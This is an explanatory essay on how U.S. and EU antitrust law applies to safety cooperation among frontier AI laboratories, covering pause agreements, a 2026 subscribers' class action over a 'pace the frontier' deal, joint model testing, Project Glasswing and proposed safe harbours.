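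### Agreeing with competitors

Courts usually apply two tests under Section 1, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide customers or restrict output as illegal "per se", meaning that the companies can't defend them by showing good results. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Most joint safety work would fall under the rule of reason and, in Felstead's view, would probably survive it. An agreement to delay models is the hard case because it restricts output.

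Good intentions may protect a laboratory less than it expects. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to poor work and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument. It held that the rule of reason lets companies show that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is bad. If the engineers wanted an exception, they had to ask Congress. The main public argument for pacing AI is that competition makes laboratories careless, which looks very similar to the engineers' argument.

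A laboratory's lawyer would therefore try to show that an agreement improves the product or makes it possible. Sports leagues have had some success with this argument, since teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. Felstead thinks a shared, independent auditor with objective tests might support a similar argument for AI. He applies the law to four versions of a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would pause work on models that fail tests for dangerous abilities.

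| Version | What each laboratory promises | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; it decides alone, under public pressure | Low, if there is truly no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To pause if any laboratory in the contract reports a failed test | Considerable; a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | To pause if its auditor reports that its own or another's model failed | Still a possible restriction, with a somewhat better defence |
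| Pause required by law | To obey the law | None |

The last row shows why a laboratory that sincerely wants everyone to slow down might prefer regulation to a contract, even if both would delay the same models by the same number of weeks.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting a competitor requires the competitor's consent, so Felstead thinks carrying out the promise could create an illegal agreement. The charter is vague about what would trigger the promise, and the problem may never arise.

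Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements, decisions by trade associations and looser forms of coordination whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, passes a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves real competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that an agreement on a standard will normally escape the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

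- any affected company can take part in choosing the standard;
- the procedure is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with the standard;
- everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An agreement that fails a condition isn't automatically illegal, but the companies then have to examine its actual effects. The third condition limits what a safety standard can achieve, because a safeguard against pandemics does little good if the least careful developer can ignore it. Companies that want a compulsory standard have to ask a government for one.

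In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in total under Article 101. In discussions about systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, they and Daimler had agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the scheme. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. Laboratories that agreed on a maximum strictness for their filters, perhaps to stop customers leaving for a more permissive product, would be close to the carmakers' position. An agreed minimum that each laboratory could exceed would be much easier to defend.

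### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first large test of these rules in AI began on September 18, 2026, when four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

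In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies made the deal mostly in public on September 12, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it. The plaintiffs say coordination began earlier, and cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

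The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their complaint therefore closely follows the distinction in Noerr and Pennington.

A court can infer an agreement from a public exchange. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter of demands that named all eight as recipients, and the distributors then acted alike. The Supreme Court held that knowing of the plan and taking part in it was enough to establish an agreement. The subscribers can argue that Amodei issued the invitation and three rivals accepted within hours.

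The content of Altman's acceptance is a weakness in the plaintiffs' case. In the post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" but made only one specific commitment, to admit independent evaluators, which doesn't restrict output. He also wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on providing confidence in its safety. The plaintiffs may call that an admission that he was ready to coordinate without permission, while OpenAI can say he was describing steps it could take alone. The July statement is even weaker evidence for the plaintiffs, because it asked governments to support a global slowdown, and petitioning immunity protects such requests.

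The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. They paid for a real product, so their loss is the difference between that product and the better or cheaper models that competition would have produced, which nobody can observe. The sums could still be large. If, hypothetically, 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the loss would be $120 million, and antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their loss plus legal fees.

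SpaceXAI first responded on procedural grounds. It tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which would move the dispute to a private forum. According to Koenig (2026), the plaintiffs urged the judge on October 27 not to allow this. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on November 16 that the judge had denied the request to separate. That decision keeps the four companies in one lawsuit, but it doesn't establish that they made an agreement or that anyone lost money. At that stage, the class was still a proposed one.

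### Joint tests and limited access

Laboratories can cooperate on safety without agreeing on when to release anything. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models and published the results. This probably carried little antitrust risk, because any customer could have done something similar and neither company promised to change its release plans.

Its main limitation was that it covered only models already on sale. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have been the reason. That is a guess, and ordinary secrecy would explain the choice equally well, since few companies want a competitor to study an unreleased product. But testing before release does raise a legal problem, because the competitor learns roughly what the model can do and when it will appear. Courts are suspicious of exchanges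 of future prices and product plans, because rivals that know each other's plans can compete less hard without ever agreeing to.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a consortium to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure with its Mythos model. Members got access to Mythos Preview that others couldn't buy. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, describes an April 2026 article in the competition policy publication ProMarket. The article argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

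The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a seller acting alone may generally choose its customers. If Anthropic alone decided which companies to trust with a strong hacking tool, the case against Glasswing is weak. It would be stronger if members had helped keep their own competitors out. Even then, under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a court wouldn't condemn the exclusion automatically unless the group had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete.

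A security firm in the consortium might find flaws in a day that take an outside firm selling the same service a month. The outside firm could then lose most of its customers before it got the model, though it would lose very little if other models were nearly as good. Evidence that Anthropic applied the same security checks to every applicant would help its defence, while evidence that it rejected a well-protected firm at a member's request would badly damage it.

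### The missing guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000. The agencies would presume a collaboration lawful if it fell within a "safety zone", for example if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts competed with a joint research project. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

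In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into a replacement. The Justice Department asked for comments by April 24 on subjects including information sharing, algorithmic pricing and new technologies. On July 1, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still under way. After the comment period closed, aicentral also said the agencies had not issued a replacement.

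New guidelines modeled on the old ones might not help the largest laboratories. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed raising the threshold for research collaborations to 25% of the market, but the leading developers' combined share could easily exceed that. Guidelines also bind only the agencies that write them, so the four subscribers could have sued even if the FTC had approved of Amodei's entire essay.

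The February inquiry was a request for advice, not an investigation of any company. The FTC has a separate investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which one of its officials confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. Axios described its subject as AI safety. The FTC enforces consumer protection law as well as antitrust law, so the investigation's existence isn't evidence that officials suspect the laboratories of collusion.

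### Proposed safe harbours

Felstead wants Congress or the agencies to give safety cooperation clearer protection. One way is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason to companies that do joint research under a contract. If they notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not triple that amount. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify today, but agreements that restrict what the partners sell do not. Felstead would therefore add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and allow outside review.

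Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance to prevent or reduce a "frontier model risk". Its draft would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

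A laboratory could also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned collaboration. This "business review" needs no new law, and the laboratory has to write down exactly what it intends to do. But a favourable answer doesn't stop a private lawsuit.

Some of the objections come from people who could block an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said in a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves. He also wants new guidelines, which is consistent with his objection because guidelines explain the existing law, while an exemption suspends part of it.

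Ownership ties are another reason for caution about an exemption. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Shareholders with stakes that large already have some reason to prefer weaker competition, and an exemption would let the companies talk more freely.

The Law Reform Institute's wording also depends on purpose, which outsiders find hard to judge. Two laboratories might exchange release dates because they sincerely want time to test for a shared danger, but each would still learn when it could safely put off a price cut. A safe harbour that listed the permitted information, such as test results, attack methods and incident reports, would avoid that problem and cover most of what safety researchers need. The case for exempting pauses is weaker because a legislature that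 thinks a pause is necessary can require one. Laboratories would then need no exemption and would not have to trust their rivals to comply.

### Precautions for laboratories and officials

A laboratory that wants its method to become a standard can avoid most of these problems by giving up control early. It should let any affected developer join the group that writes the standard, including small ones and makers of open-weight models, and limit each company to one vote. The group should publish its drafts and its reasons for rejecting proposals. When someone asks whether a particular product complies, nobody from a competing company should draft the answer.

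Officials should secure licences before requiring a patented method, because once developers have built their systems around it, its owner can charge them almost as much as it would cost to rebuild. A written promise of free use should cover pending patent applications as well as granted patents, and should bind anyone who later buys the patents. If a laboratory won't make that promise, officials can still consider its evidence but should look for a requirement that developers can meet without the patented method.

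Rivals can most easily comply using their own methods when a rule sets a result, such as a cap on how many dangerous requests a filter misses. A court also has less reason to suspect the company that sponsored such a rule, because the rule doesn't require a design that the company could own.

Staff who work with competitors need a short list of subjects to avoid: prices, customers, computing purchases, training schedules and release dates. A researcher can tell a rival that a particular attack defeats a type of filter. But if she adds that her company will hold its next model until March because of it, she gives the rival a reason to compete less hard until then. When a joint test requires an unreleased model, an outside evaluator can run the test and share only the safety findings. Each laboratory can then decide independently whether to delay its release and record its reasons.
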